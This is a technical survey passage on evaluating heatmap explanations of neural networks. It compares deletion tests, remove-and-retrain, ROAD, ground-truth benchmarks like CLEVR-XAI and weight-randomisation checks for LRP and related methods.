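A heatmap can also beat random deletion for the wrong reason. In the 2021 review, Integrated Gradients was far ahead of random deletion at the stage where the review suspects an adversarial effect. Random deletion is unlikely to delete the most sensitive pixels, so comparing a heatmap with it can't show how much of the fall in output comes from those pixels.

A closer control would keep the shape of the deletions and change only their relation to the image, for example by using the heatmap of a different photograph. Jain and colleagues came close to this in their ViT-S test, which included heatmaps from other networks. The network's own heatmap outperformed all of them, which is better evidence that the scores reflect that particular network than outperforming random scores would be.

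### Is the response to strange inputs a fact about the model?

One can also reject the objection altogether, on the grounds that a deletion test measures how a particular network responds when certain parts of its input change. If the output falls, that is how the network responds, whether or not it was trained on such inputs.

Hase and colleagues argue that, for a single trained model, there is no doubt about what caused the output to fall, because the tester replaced some inputs and changed nothing else. A model that had learned to handle such replacements would be a different model. They therefore consider Hooker's version of the objection too weak and offer another.

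People expect a relevance score to reflect what the model learned to treat as evidence. On inputs unlike the training data, the output may instead depend on the random starting weights and on settings the designer chose for other reasons. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with a BERT model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. Deleting the word leaves a mask token in its place. The word's importance is the difference between the output for the word and the output for the mask token, which never appeared in the classifier's training data.

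Suppose two such models both give "great" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask 0.2 and the other gives it 0.9. The deletion score for "great" is then 0.75 in the first model and 0.05 in the second, although both treat the word the same way.

Feng and colleagues further trained the networks in their input reduction study to be unsure about reduced inputs. On the paragraph questions, accuracy hardly changed (77.41% before and 78.03% after), but the average length of the reduced question rose from 2.27 words to 4.97. Two networks that answer ordinary questions about equally well can therefore get very different results when a tester removes words.

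The random start also affects outputs on ordinary inputs, as Hase and colleagues acknowledge, so the difference is one of degree. Whether it matters depends on the use. To predict how a camera system will behave when dirt covers part of the lens, we need to know how it responds to holes in the image. That response helps explain why the system recognised a dog in a clear photograph only to the extent that it comes from the missing parts of the dog.

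## Can the test be repaired by retraining or by more natural replacements?

If a network is trained on images with holes, such images are no longer outside its training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) therefore proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Others keep the original network and fill the holes with something more natural, or train the network on incomplete inputs before explaining it.

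### Remove and retrain

ROAR has four steps:

1. Train a network and compute a heatmap for every image in both the training set and the test set.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the pixels, starting with the highest-scoring ones, with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network of the same design, from a random start, on the altered training images and their original labels.
4. Measure the new network's accuracy on the altered test images.

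Lower accuracy in the retrained network indicates better heatmaps. Because this network trains on images with mean-coloured gaps, it can learn that the gaps carry no information.

Hooker and colleagues first tried this on artificial data where they knew the right answer. Each example had 16 inputs:

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

The label is the sign of the random number z. All inputs share the noise η, and each also has its own separate noise ε. The lists a and d each hold 16 fixed numbers, but only the first four numbers in a are nonzero, so only four inputs contain information about the label. Hooker and her co-authors fitted a linear model to the data and deleted the inputs in the correct order, in random order and in reverse order.

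The reverse order is the worst possible ranking because it deletes the 12 uninformative inputs first. Accuracy still fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it didn't fall until all 12, or 75% of the inputs, were gone.

Hooker and colleagues conclude that the test without retraining had mistaken a bad ranking for a good one. But the original model had a use for the other 12 inputs. They contain the shared noise η, so the model can subtract it from the informative inputs. Take three inputs x₁ = z + n, x₂ = z and x₃ = n, and the model

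f = (x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃)/3

which always equals z. Setting x₃ to zero changes the output to z + n/3, which sometimes has the wrong sign. A retrained model can use x₂ alone and lose nothing. Deletion without retraining correctly finds that this model used x₃, and ROAR correctly finds that the label can be predicted without it. ROAR measures what information about the label is left in the data, which is a different question from what a given model used.

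### Results on photographs

For photographs, Hooker and colleagues used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Food-101 (dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species). They deleted between 10% and 90% of the pixels and trained five new networks for each setting.

Deleting a random 90% of the pixels reduced the original ImageNet network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on equally damaged images reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels evidently still contained most of the information about the label, so the drop to 0.5% mainly reflects how the original network responds to images with missing pixels.

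The comparison covered sensitivity analysis, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, as well as three ways of combining heatmaps from 15 noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad averages the heatmaps, SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores before averaging, and VarGrad takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues cite LRP but didn't test it, and they warn against applying their results to methods they left out. The table shows accuracy after retraining with 90% of the pixels deleted.

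| Order of deletion | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (sensitivity) | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
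| VarGrad (sensitivity) | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

The three basic methods did worse than random order and worse than an edge detector that doesn't use the network. Without retraining, they had all appeared to work. Plain SmoothGrad didn't improve them. On Food-101, networks still reached 83.14% accuracy after losing the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest when applied to sensitivity analysis. The paper says the basic methods did worse than random order at every level of deletion, but in its results guided backpropagation did slightly better than random order on all three datasets when only 10% of the pixels were deleted.

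The basic methods did poorly partly because they ranked pixels from most positive to most negative. Deleting the top 90% left the pixels with the most negative scores, which can be just as informative to a new network. On Birdsnap, networks trained only on the top tenth of pixels ranked by Integrated Gradients reached 62.64% accuracy, compared with 60.30% for the bottom tenth and 37–38% for a random tenth. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores, which ranks pixels by the size of their scores and ignores the sign, all three methods did slightly better than random. Anyone running ROAR on LRP would also have to choose whether to ignore the sign, since LRP scores can be negative too.

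### What a new network can't reveal

The heatmaps explain the original network, not the retrained one. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the deleted inputs were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the inputs may have been useless or redundant.

Suppose every bird in a dataset can be recognised equally well by its beak or its wings, and the original network uses only the beak. A faithful heatmap marks the beak. If we delete the beaks and train a new network on the altered images, it learns to use the wings and loses no accuracy, so the faithful heatmap scores no better than one that marks the sky.

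Hooker and colleagues suggest deleting different shares of the pixels and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy once the last redundant input is gone. But a faithful heatmap need not rank the wings second, because the original network ignored them. Hooker and colleagues concede that for decision stumps, very simple classifiers that ignore some of their inputs, a random ranking can beat the best possible one unless the scores are recomputed after each retraining. They consider recomputing them unnecessary for deep networks. That may be too optimistic, since a deep network can also rely very little on some of its inputs.

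The shape of the holes can also reveal the class. If a heatmap marks exactly the strokes of a handwritten 0, painting them grey leaves a grey 0 on a black background. The original network may fail to recognise it, but the new one trains on such images and can learn to identify the digit from the hole. An accurate heatmap then gets a bad score because the new network's accuracy stays high. If the heatmap explains the class that the original network predicted, the holes may even reveal that prediction to the new network.

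### A bias towards blurry heatmaps

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, object to ROAR on different grounds, in an argument that dates back to a first version from 2023. It uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The argument goes as follows:

1. Let X be the image, Y its label, A the heatmap, and Z the network together with the explanation method. Then I(Z; A | X) is how much the heatmap reveals about the network and the method to someone who already has the image.
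2. Now change the heatmap to Ã by an operation that uses nothing but the heatmap, such as blurring it. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, this can't add information: I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X).
3. ROAR depends on another quantity, I(X′; Y), which is how much the altered image X′ still reveals about the label. The less it reveals, the lower the accuracy of the new network and the better the ROAR score.
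4. The inequality in step 2 doesn't stop blurring from lowering I(X′; Y). A heatmap can therefore get a better ROAR score while revealing less about the network.

Song and colleagues prove the last step with an image of two pixels, each randomly 0 or 1, whose label is the value of the first pixel. The heatmap is (2, 1) or (1, 2) with equal probability, depending on Z. Deleting the higher-scoring pixel removes the label half of the time, so a new classifier can still reach 75% accuracy. The operation then replaces both scores with their sum and subtracts a small ε from the second, so the heatmap is always (3, 3 − ε) and contains no information about Z. But deletion now always removes the first pixel, and accuracy drops to 50%, the same as guessing.

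A heatmap with less information isn't necessarily less faithful, so the theorem is less damaging than it may sound. Multiplying every score by −1 preserves all the information but reverses the ranking, while blurring might discard noise and bring the ranking closer to what the network used. Stronger evidence comes from deletions chosen without using any network. Song and colleagues deleted either random scattered pixels or one random rectangle of the same area from images in CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, and retrained.

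| Share of image deleted | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, scattered pixels | 75.56 | 72.69 | 70.99 | 67.72 | 61.95 |
| Accuracy, one rectangle | 65.86 | 43.84 | 28.15 | 17.05 | 5.33 |

A random rectangle scores far better on ROAR than random pixels do, although both are equally uninformative about the network. This happens because the new network, trained on the altered images, can learn to fill in scattered gaps from neighbouring pixels but can't learn to restore a bird's missing head.

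In the study by Wang and Wang, which used no retraining, scattered deletions had the advantage because they created more artificial edges. Retraining removes that advantage and gives one to compact deletions instead. The large lead of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad in the ROAR results may therefore come partly from the shape of their deletions. Hooker and colleagues observed that these two methods appeared to remove whole objects, while the others deleted pixels all over the image.

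Song and colleagues also filtered heatmaps from three datasets, using either a light blur or a maximum filter, which gives each pixel the highest score in its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. Across 81 combinations of dataset, heatmap and share of deleted pixels, the blur improved the ROAR score in 76 and the maximum filter in 74, although some differences were small. Results were inconclusive for Grad-CAM, whose heatmaps are already smooth. The tests included gradient times input, the closest relative of LRP-0, but not LRP itself.

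Without any blurring, the roughness of the heatmaps' deletion masks explained between 82% and 95% of the variation in accuracy between methods in a straight-line fit, depending on the dataset and the share deleted. Song and colleagues measured roughness by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. This is a correlation across a handful of methods, so smoother methods might also be better for other reasons. Song and colleagues would keep ROAR but recommend reporting total variation next to its scores.

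### Filling the holes

Yao Rong and others proposed ROAD ("remove and debias") in 2022 to stop the deleted areas from revealing the class. ROAD sets each deleted pixel to a weighted average of its neighbours. Some neighbours may be missing too, so it solves for all the missing values together. In a single row of pixels with brightness 2, ?, ?, 8, the gaps become 4 and 6. ROAD also adds a little noise, which makes the filled areas harder to distinguish from the rest.

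A tester can run ROAD on the original network, so it measures how that network responds when smooth colour replaces part of the image. ROAD therefore comes closer than ROAR to testing what LRP is meant to explain. But the shape of the deletions still matters, because ROAD restores isolated pixels almost perfectly while turning a large hole into a blur. When Song and colleagues repeated their experiment with ROAD, blurring the heatmaps improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons, and the 3 × 3 filter improved it in 76.

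Inpainting goes further and fills the hole with content that fits the rest of the image. For example, a generative model could replace a deleted dog with grass. If the tester averaged the network's output over many realistic fillings, the result would be close to f̄ from the previous section, so the fall in output would measure the lost evidence rather than the strangeness of the altered image.

Inpainting works only if the fillings are realistic. Qiu and colleagues point out that an image can look plausible and still differ from the training data, and that generative models are slow. They also question whether inpainting counts as deletion, since it replaces one set of features with another. If inpainting gives a dog the head of a different breed, the classifier's score for the original breed falls partly because of the new evidence for the other breed.

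Even perfect inpainting has the problem with redundancy. Let f = x₁, and suppose that x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data. If we delete x₁ at (1, 1), the inpainting model will use x₂ to fill in a 1. The output stays the same, even though the network uses only x₁. Inpainting keeps the original network, but it measures only the information that the deleted part adds to what the rest of the image implies, so the result depends on the data as well as on the network.

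### Training on incomplete texts

Hase and colleagues changed the training instead. For every text in a training batch, they added a copy that kept only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, with the same label as the original.

Hase and colleagues argue that an incomplete text can keep its original label in training, even if the decisive word is gone, because the network can learn how likely each label is given the remaining words. If 70% of the reviews with the same remaining words are negative, the best output is 70% for "negative". The output for an incomplete text then approaches the average over its plausible completions, without anyone having to write them.

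With ordinary training, the deletion method had mattered. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the better of blocked attention and the mask token beat the third-best of the five methods they compared by up to 1.61 points for BERT and 5.48 for RoBERTa. On short film reviews, the margin was up to 2.42 points for BERT and 4.72 for RoBERTa.

Training BERT on incomplete texts raised its accuracy on altered SNLI texts by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between the replacements. With 80% of the words deleted, blocked attention and zero vectors still differed by 2.23 points. Hase and colleagues left the language model's fillings out of this part because these took over ten times as long as the other replacements. Across six datasets, the training lowered accuracy on complete texts by only about 0.7 points on average.

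The explanation scores changed much more. The table shows comprehensiveness, which is how many percentage points the output falls when the highest-scoring words are deleted. Higher is better.

| Dataset | LIME, ordinary training | LIME, incomplete texts | Integrated Gradients, ordinary training | Integrated Gradients, incomplete texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 82.18 | 75.34 | 34.01 | 43.22 |
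| BoolQ | 52.02 | 36.25 | 16.80 | 12.20 |
| Evidence Inference | 47.60 | 33.97 | 26.51 | 20.87 |
| FEVER | 33.86 | 22.06 | 17.81 | 13.69 |
| MultiRC | 39.75 | 28.57 | 15.53 | 11.84 |

Most scores fell, and LIME's score on FEVER fell by about a third. Hase and colleagues explain the drop by arguing that strange inputs make it easier to find deletions that push the output to an extreme. But the experiment can't distinguish this explanation from another, that the training taught the networks to depend less on any one word. In that case, the new scores would correctly describe different networks.

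LIME beat Integrated Gradients on all five datasets with either kind of training, and it also did so on sufficiency. This wide gap therefore doesn't depend on strange inputs, unlike the narrower gap between LIME and Anchors, which reversed on SNLI. However, LIME had an advantage because it computed its scores by blocking attention to words, as the test did. Hase and colleagues didn't test LRP.

The deletions in training are also random, while those in the test are chosen using an explanation. Choosing the training deletions the same way would need up to a thousand times as many runs of the network. Hase and colleagues did this only in the last round of training, and the resulting scores were sometimes close to those of ordinary networks.

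If developers train a network this way from the start, they can use the test to learn what the network they use relied on for each text. ROAR can't show this, because it evaluates a whole set of explanations at once, on networks nobody uses. But retraining an existing network this way produces a different network, and the new network's scores are little evidence of what the old one relied on.

F-Fidelity, which Xu Zheng and others proposed in 2025, trains the existing network a little further on inputs with random parts missing. The test then deletes only a random portion of the highest-scoring parts of each input, so that no input lacks more than the network has learned to handle. The parts removed in training don't depend on any heatmap, so the network can't learn the class from their shape. However, the test measures the fine-tuned network, which is probably closer to the original than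 a retrained one would be but can still respond differently. The input reduction study by Feng and colleagues showed that further training can double the number of words a network needs while leaving its accuracy almost unchanged.

### LRP under plain deletion and ROAD

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) compares LRP with its own method, SEAMS, which searches each image for a small set of pixels that is enough to preserve the network's output. The comparison included two LRP variants, AttnLRP and one labelled C-LRP, and used ImageNet photographs and two image transformers that were not retrained.

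In the plain test, Trędowicz and colleagues deleted the least relevant pixels first, replaced them with the mean colour, and averaged the probability of the class over the curve. They then repeated this with ROAD's filling on the same images and heatmaps. They also used ROAD in the MoRF order, where lower is better, and with only the top 10% of pixels kept. These are the results for ViT-B/16, in percent:

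| Method | Plain, LeRF (higher is better) | ROAD, LeRF (higher is better) | ROAD, top 10% kept (higher is better) | ROAD, MoRF (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 68.1 | 80.2 | 74.2 | 39.7 |
| DAVE | 61.9 | 76.7 | 56.4 | 64.7 |
| iGOS++ | 59.3 | 76.2 | 42.8 | 27.4 |
| LeGrad | 56.4 | 71.3 | 26.0 | 23.2 |
| C-LRP | 55.7 | 71.6 | 30.8 | 23.2 |
| Extremal Perturbations | 55.7 | 70.4 | 23.7 | 44.4 |
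| AttnLRP | 54.8 | 76.6 | 54.8 | 66.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 54.0 | 83.1 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| Gradient times input | 41.7 | 79.6 | 27.5 | 55.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 40.2 | 65.8 | 14.3 | 52.7 |

The first two columns differ only in how the test fills in the deleted parts of the image, but the order of the methods changes considerably. Integrated Gradients moves from eighth place to first and gradient times input from ninth to third. AttnLRP is slightly behind C-LRP in the plain test but five points ahead of it with ROAD. On the other transformer, DeiT-III-B/16, Integrated Gradients also rises from eighth to first, and AttnLRP from sixth to third. (C-LRP didn't run on that network.) Only the top and bottom of the ranking are fairly stable on both networks, with SEAMS in first or second place and SmoothGrad near the bottom.

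Reversing the order of deletion affects the two LRP variants even more. In the MoRF order, C-LRP ties for the best score and AttnLRP has the worst. With the top 10% of pixels kept, AttnLRP is far ahead. Achtibat and colleagues found that AttnLRP beat Integrated Gradients by a wide margin on ImageNet. Here the two score nearly the same in the plain test, and Integrated Gradients is ahead in both full ROAD tests.

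Trędowicz and colleagues attribute part of the change to methods with negative scores, because smoothing over evidence against the class can raise the output.

ROAD's filling also favours scattered pixels when the test keeps the top of the ranking, because it can reconstruct the image from an evenly spread sample. On a smaller transformer, ViT-S/16, keeping a random 10% of the pixels preserved a class probability of 51.6%, compared with 28.3% for the top 10% according to Integrated Gradients and 13.5% for a box in the centre of the image. In the MoRF order, the same reconstruction works against scattered heatmaps by restoring the pixels they delete. If AttnLRP's top pixels are more scattered than C-LRP's, this could explain why the two methods swap places. The study doesn't report how scattered they are, and its random control used other networks, so it is unclear how much of AttnLRP's 54.8%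 random pixels would also have achieved.

The masks also worked on a network that wasn't used to produce them. The top 10% of pixels that SEAMS chose for ViT-S/16 preserved a class probability of 58.8% on that network and 53.6% on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network. Trędowicz and colleagues take this as evidence that SEAMS doesn't merely exploit the network it was optimised on. It also means that a method can score highly in this test by choosing pixels that would let almost any good classifier recognise the object, whether or not the network being explained relied on them.

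## Do tests that delete nothing reach the same verdict?

If a test leaves the input unchanged, distribution shift can't explain its result. Such a test needs either a task where researchers already know which inputs matter, or some property that every faithful heatmap should have. LRP has done well on tasks with a known answer. But some LRP rules did badly when researchers checked whether heatmaps depend on the network's upper layers.

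### Pictures with a known answer

CLEVR is a collection of computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes on a grey surface, with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Leila Arras, Ahmed Osman and Wojciech Samek turned it into a test for heatmaps in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. They generated 10,000 new pictures with 3 to 10 objects each, and 39,761 simple questions, each about a single object. Because a program drew the pictures, it could mark exactly which pixels belong to the object in each question.

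They explained a network that answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, and compared the methods on those questions only. Mass accuracy is the share of the total relevance that lies on the target object. For rank accuracy, they took as many of the highest-scoring pixels as the object has pixels, and calculated the share that lie on the object. The target covers only 428 of the 16,384 pixels on average, so a heatmap that gave every pixel equal relevance would have a mass accuracy of about 0.03.

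| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, α = 1, with a special input rule | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| LRP, α = 1 in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Deconvolution | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 |

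LRP came first, as it had in the deletion tests on photographs, but the rest of the order was different. Deconvolution came second in those tests, ahead of sensitivity analysis, and here it was near the bottom.

The best LRP rule also differs. Samek and colleagues had found LRP-epsilon slightly better than LRP-alpha-beta on photographs, but on CLEVR-XAI, LRP-epsilon "performed very poorly" when used in every layer. Using it only in the last three layers worked about as well as the best combination. Part of the reason may be that the network received brightness values from 0 to 1, so the grey background wasn't zero. Arras, Osman and Samek expect that gradient times input would have done better if the average had been subtracted from the pixel values, because the background would then have scored close to zero. The same should apply to LRP-epsilon with a small ε, which is nearly the same method.

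Every method's settings were chosen on the benchmark itself, so the table shows each method at its best. Integrated Gradients scored 0.27 with a black reference image and 0.71 with the average colour. Someone without an answer key couldn't tune a method this way. LRP depends less on this tuning, because its best settings are the ones that deep Taylor decomposition recommends. With the same settings, LRP also led on harder questions about the same pictures, with a mass accuracy of 0.82 against 0.67 for Integrated Gradients.

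The mass accuracies are probably inflated, since most methods did best when the researchers squared the scores. If a pixel on the object scores 3 and one outside it scores 1, the object has 75% of the relevance before squaring and 90% after. Squaring also removes the signs, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a method can identify evidence against an answer.

The answer key is right only if the network used the target object. Arras, Osman and Samek checked this with questions about colour, which a network can answer only from the object itself, and LRP's mass accuracy was about the same (0.87). They were right to leave out questions the network answered wrongly. When asked about the colour of a yellow rubber ball, for example, the network answered "brown", and the heatmaps marked a small brown cylinder. Every method had a mass accuracy of zero on that question, although the heatmaps probably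 showed correctly which object the network had used.

### Adding and subtracting numbers

Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, ran both a test with a known answer and a deletion test on LSTMs, networks that process a sequence one item at a time and keep a memory of earlier items. An LSTM controls its memory with gates, units whose values, between 0 and 1, multiply other signals.

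In the test with a known answer, the network reads a list of random numbers, two of which are in a separate slot, and has to subtract the second of these from the first. If the two are 0.9 and 0.6, the output should be 0.3, and a good explanation gives them scores of 0.9 and −0.6 and every other number zero. Arras and her co-authors trained 50 LSTMs, each with a single memory cell, and tested the explanations on 2,500 lists.

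The deletion test used a larger LSTM that sorts film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Up to three words were removed from each of 1,849 sentences. In the last column of the table, 0 is the effect of removing random words, and 100 is the effect of removing the words whose individual removal lowers the class probability most.

| Method | Correlation with first number (ideal 1) | Correlation with second number (ideal −1) | Relevance on the two numbers | Word deletion |
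|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, gate gets nothing | 0.99 | −0.99 | 99% | 97 |
| LRP, gate gets half | 0.08 | −0.29 | 42% | −3 |
| LRP, gate gets a proportional share | 0.03 | −0.08 | 15% | 15 |
| Gradient times input | 0.98 | −0.99 | 98% | 66 |
| Occlusion | 0.99 | −0.69 | 25% | 96 |
| Contextual decomposition | −0.26 | −0.50 | 49% | 92 |

Occlusion here sets one input at a time to zero. Contextual decomposition splits the LSTM's memory into a part that comes from one word and a part that comes from the rest.

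One version of LRP, which gives all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate when the two are multiplied, did well on both tests. This agreement is good evidence for that version because the subtraction test has no replacement value that could favour LRP. Correlation also ignores constant offsets, so a method that compared the numbers with their average of 0.75 instead of with zero would score just as well.

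The tests disagree about occlusion and contextual decomposition, which nearly matched LRP on word deletion but failed at subtraction. In the case of occlusion, Arras and colleagues suspect distribution shift. The network had always seen two relevant numbers in training, and setting one to zero confused it. A deletion test is unlikely to expose this fault, since it measures almost the same thing that occlusion computes. (On simple addition, where the order of the numbers doesn't matter, occlusion and contextual decomposition both did nearly perfectly.)

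The equal split between factors failed both tests, although AttnLRP later used it successfully in transformers. Its justification from Shapley values evidently doesn't make it work in every kind of network. Giving the gate no relevance also has limits, since *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) reports that this rule does worse on the arithmetic tasks when the LSTM has more memory cells. The proposed reason is that such networks may store the numbers partly in the gates, in which case the gates should receive some of the relevance.

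### Boxes around objects

The localisation study by Kohlbrenner and colleagues, in which the combined LRP rules did best, also scored heatmaps of intact photographs. Agreement with boxes around objects is weaker evidence than agreement with a known answer, because the background of a photograph often contains information a network can use, while the background in CLEVR-XAI is the same grey surface in every picture. Bach and colleagues had rejected outlines for a similar reason. *Ground Truth Evaluation* cites networks that fail to recognise a cow on a beach, or that see a "herd of sheep" in an empty hilly landscape. To show that their networks relied mainly on the objects, Kohlbrenner and colleagues had to cover parts of the photographs, so their evidence isn't independent of deletion.

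A photograph with one object also can't show whether a heatmap depends on the class. On ImageNet, guided backpropagation put 71.0% of its relevance inside the boxes, close to the 71.4% for the best combined rules. Yet in the photograph of a cat and a dog, its heatmaps for the two animals were nearly the same.

### Randomising the upper layers

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and others proposed a check for this kind of fault. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. The last layer determines which class gets the highest output, so a heatmap that stays the same when that layer's weights are random can't explain that result.

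Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, applied the check to LRP and related methods on a small CIFAR-10 network, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Several failed, including LRP-alpha-beta with its usual settings. They also compared explanations for two classes without changing any weights. With α = 1, the VGG-16 heatmaps of the same picture for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical.

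To see why, write one step of the backward pass as a matrix Z, whose entry in row j and column k is the share of unit k's relevance that goes to unit j. The relevance of the inputs is then a product of such matrices, applied to the relevance at the output:

R⁽⁰⁾ = Z₁ Z₂ ⋯ Zₙ R⁽ⁿ⁾

With α = 1 and β = 0, no matrix entry is negative. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the product of non-negative matrices approaches a rank-one matrix as more are multiplied together. The columns of a rank-one matrix all point in the same direction, so the matrix turns any relevance at the output into the same heatmap, apart from its overall strength and possibly its sign.

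For example, suppose a layer splits unit A's relevance 70 to 30 between two lower units, and unit B's 40 to 60. If the layer below divides relevance in the same way, the splits become 61 to 39 and 52 to 48. After five such layers, they are 57.2 to 42.8 and 57.0 to 43.0. Each layer mixes the shares, so the result hardly depends on whether we started by explaining A or B.

Negative entries can prevent this convergence. Suppose A instead sends 2 and −1 times its relevance to the two lower units, and B sends −1 and 2. After another such layer, the factors are 5 and −4 for A and −4 and 5 for B, so the two explanations move further apart. LRP-0 avoids the convergence for this reason, since it equals gradient times input in a ReLU network and the gradient doesn't converge. DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative relevance affect each other, also avoids it.

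But negative entries don't always prevent convergence. LRP-alpha-beta still converged with α = 2, and on ResNet-50 it converged considerably even with α = 5. Larger values stopped the convergence but produced noisy heatmaps. The combined rules also converged considerably on ResNet-50.

The theorem concerns infinitely many layers, so how much it matters in practice depends on how fast convergence is. In simulations, convergence was exponentially fast. It is slower in convolutional layers because each unit passes relevance only to a small patch, so distant parts of the picture take many layers to mix.

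### The reply from LRP's developers

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues defended the methods that had failed. Most of the group had also written the original LRP paper. They started from a contradiction between two kinds of test. When they covered parts of photographs with blurred patches, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat sensitivity analysis, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. But guided backpropagation had done worse than those three gradient methods in tests that randomised the weights.

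They first object to the way of comparing heatmaps. The check uses a measure of similarity called SSIM, and a lower similarity after randomisation counts as better. For two heatmaps A and B, one factor of SSIM is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the scores within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Two unrelated patches of noise have a covariance of about zero, so this factor is close to zero. A method that ignored the network and drew random scores each time would therefore get an excellent result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks look much like noise, which gives methods based on them an advantage.

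Binder and colleagues' other objection is that part of the heatmap should stay the same when only the upper layers are randomised, because the lower layers haven't changed. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the layers above can't either, so a faithful method should give that pixel a score near zero both before and after. When they randomised the layers of VGG-16 above the twelfth, their LRP heatmaps still showed the surface of a lake and an area of grass as irrelevant.

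The case is even clearer for networks like ResNet-34, in which skip connections copy activations past some layers. After Binder and colleagues randomised one layer, the outputs for the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original outputs, so a faithful heatmap shouldn't change much either.

These objections are enough to reject the check as a way of ranking methods. A method can pass by being noisy, so passing is no merit, and the ideal amount of change is unknown. But a heatmap that stays the same is still a flaw. The lower layers that keep their trained weights explain why blank areas remain blank, but not why the areas that matter get the same pattern of scores for a cat as for a spaniel. The same ear may count for one class and against the other, depending on the weights in the last layer. The comparison between cat and spaniel used no random weights, and the proof about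 non-negative matrices doesn't use SSIM.

Binder and colleagues also don't dispute that an explanation should depend on the network's weights. In their VGG-16 demonstration, they used LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and LRP-gamma in the layers below, with γ falling from 1 to 0.01, instead of applying the positive-only rule throughout.

The positive-only rule won on CLEVR-XAI, but this doesn't show that its heatmaps depend on the answer being explained. Arras, Osman and Samek couldn't confirm any harm from convergence in their 12-layer network, and suggest that it may matter mainly in very deep ones. However, the question is also an input to the network, so it changes the activations, on which the matrices Z depend. The heatmap can therefore move from one object to another when the question changes, even if it is the same for every possible answer. A method could produce identical heatmaps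 for "metal" and "rubber" without scoring any worse on this benchmark, provided they marked the right object.

A serious objection remains to using LRP-alpha-beta in every layer to explain why a deep classifier chose one class over another. The objection doesn't apply to LRP-0, and it applies less to the combined rules, whose heatmaps for the cat and the dog differed.

It also suggests why such heatmaps can do well in deletion tests, which usually track only the output for the predicted class. In a photograph with one main object, destroying the pixels that activate the network most will lower that output, even if the heatmap would have been the same for any other class. So guided backpropagation can find important pixels and still be nearly useless for telling classes apart.

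### Stability and sensitivity

*Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, by a group that includes two of LRP's original developers, measures both how noisy heatmaps are and how much they depend on the class. It takes one image's heatmaps for all the classes, divides each by its sum, and makes them the columns of a matrix. The singular values of this matrix, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, measure how much it stretches vectors in different directions.

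A large σ₁ means that small differences at the output can produce large differences in the heatmap, so the paper uses 1/σ₁ as a measure of stability. If all the other singular values are zero, the matrix has rank one and every class gets the same heatmap. The size of all the singular values together measures sensitivity to the class. (This is not the same as sensitivity analysis.) Multiplying the two measures gives a combined score:

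SSM = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁

Three small cases with two pixels and two classes show how it works:

| Heatmaps for the two classes | Singular values | SSM |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 1 and 0 | 1.00 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 1.41 |
| (5, −4) and (−4, 5) | 9 and 1 | 1.01 |

The identical heatmaps get the lowest possible score. The heatmaps in the last pair, from the example with negative entries, differ a great deal, but they consist of large relevance values that nearly cancel, and this instability lowers their score almost as much.

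In LRP-gamma, the parameter γ controls the balance. Let c be the largest ratio of negative to positive contributions, in absolute size, at any active unit in a layer. The layer can then increase the total size of the scores by a factor of at most

1 + 2c / (1 − c + γ)

For contributions of 10 and −9, c is 0.9. The factor is 19 with γ = 0, which is LRP-0, and about 2.6 with γ = 1. These factors multiply from layer to layer, so a small γ can produce very noisy heatmaps in a deep network. A large γ brings the rule close to the positive-only rule, including the convergence that Sixt and colleagues described.

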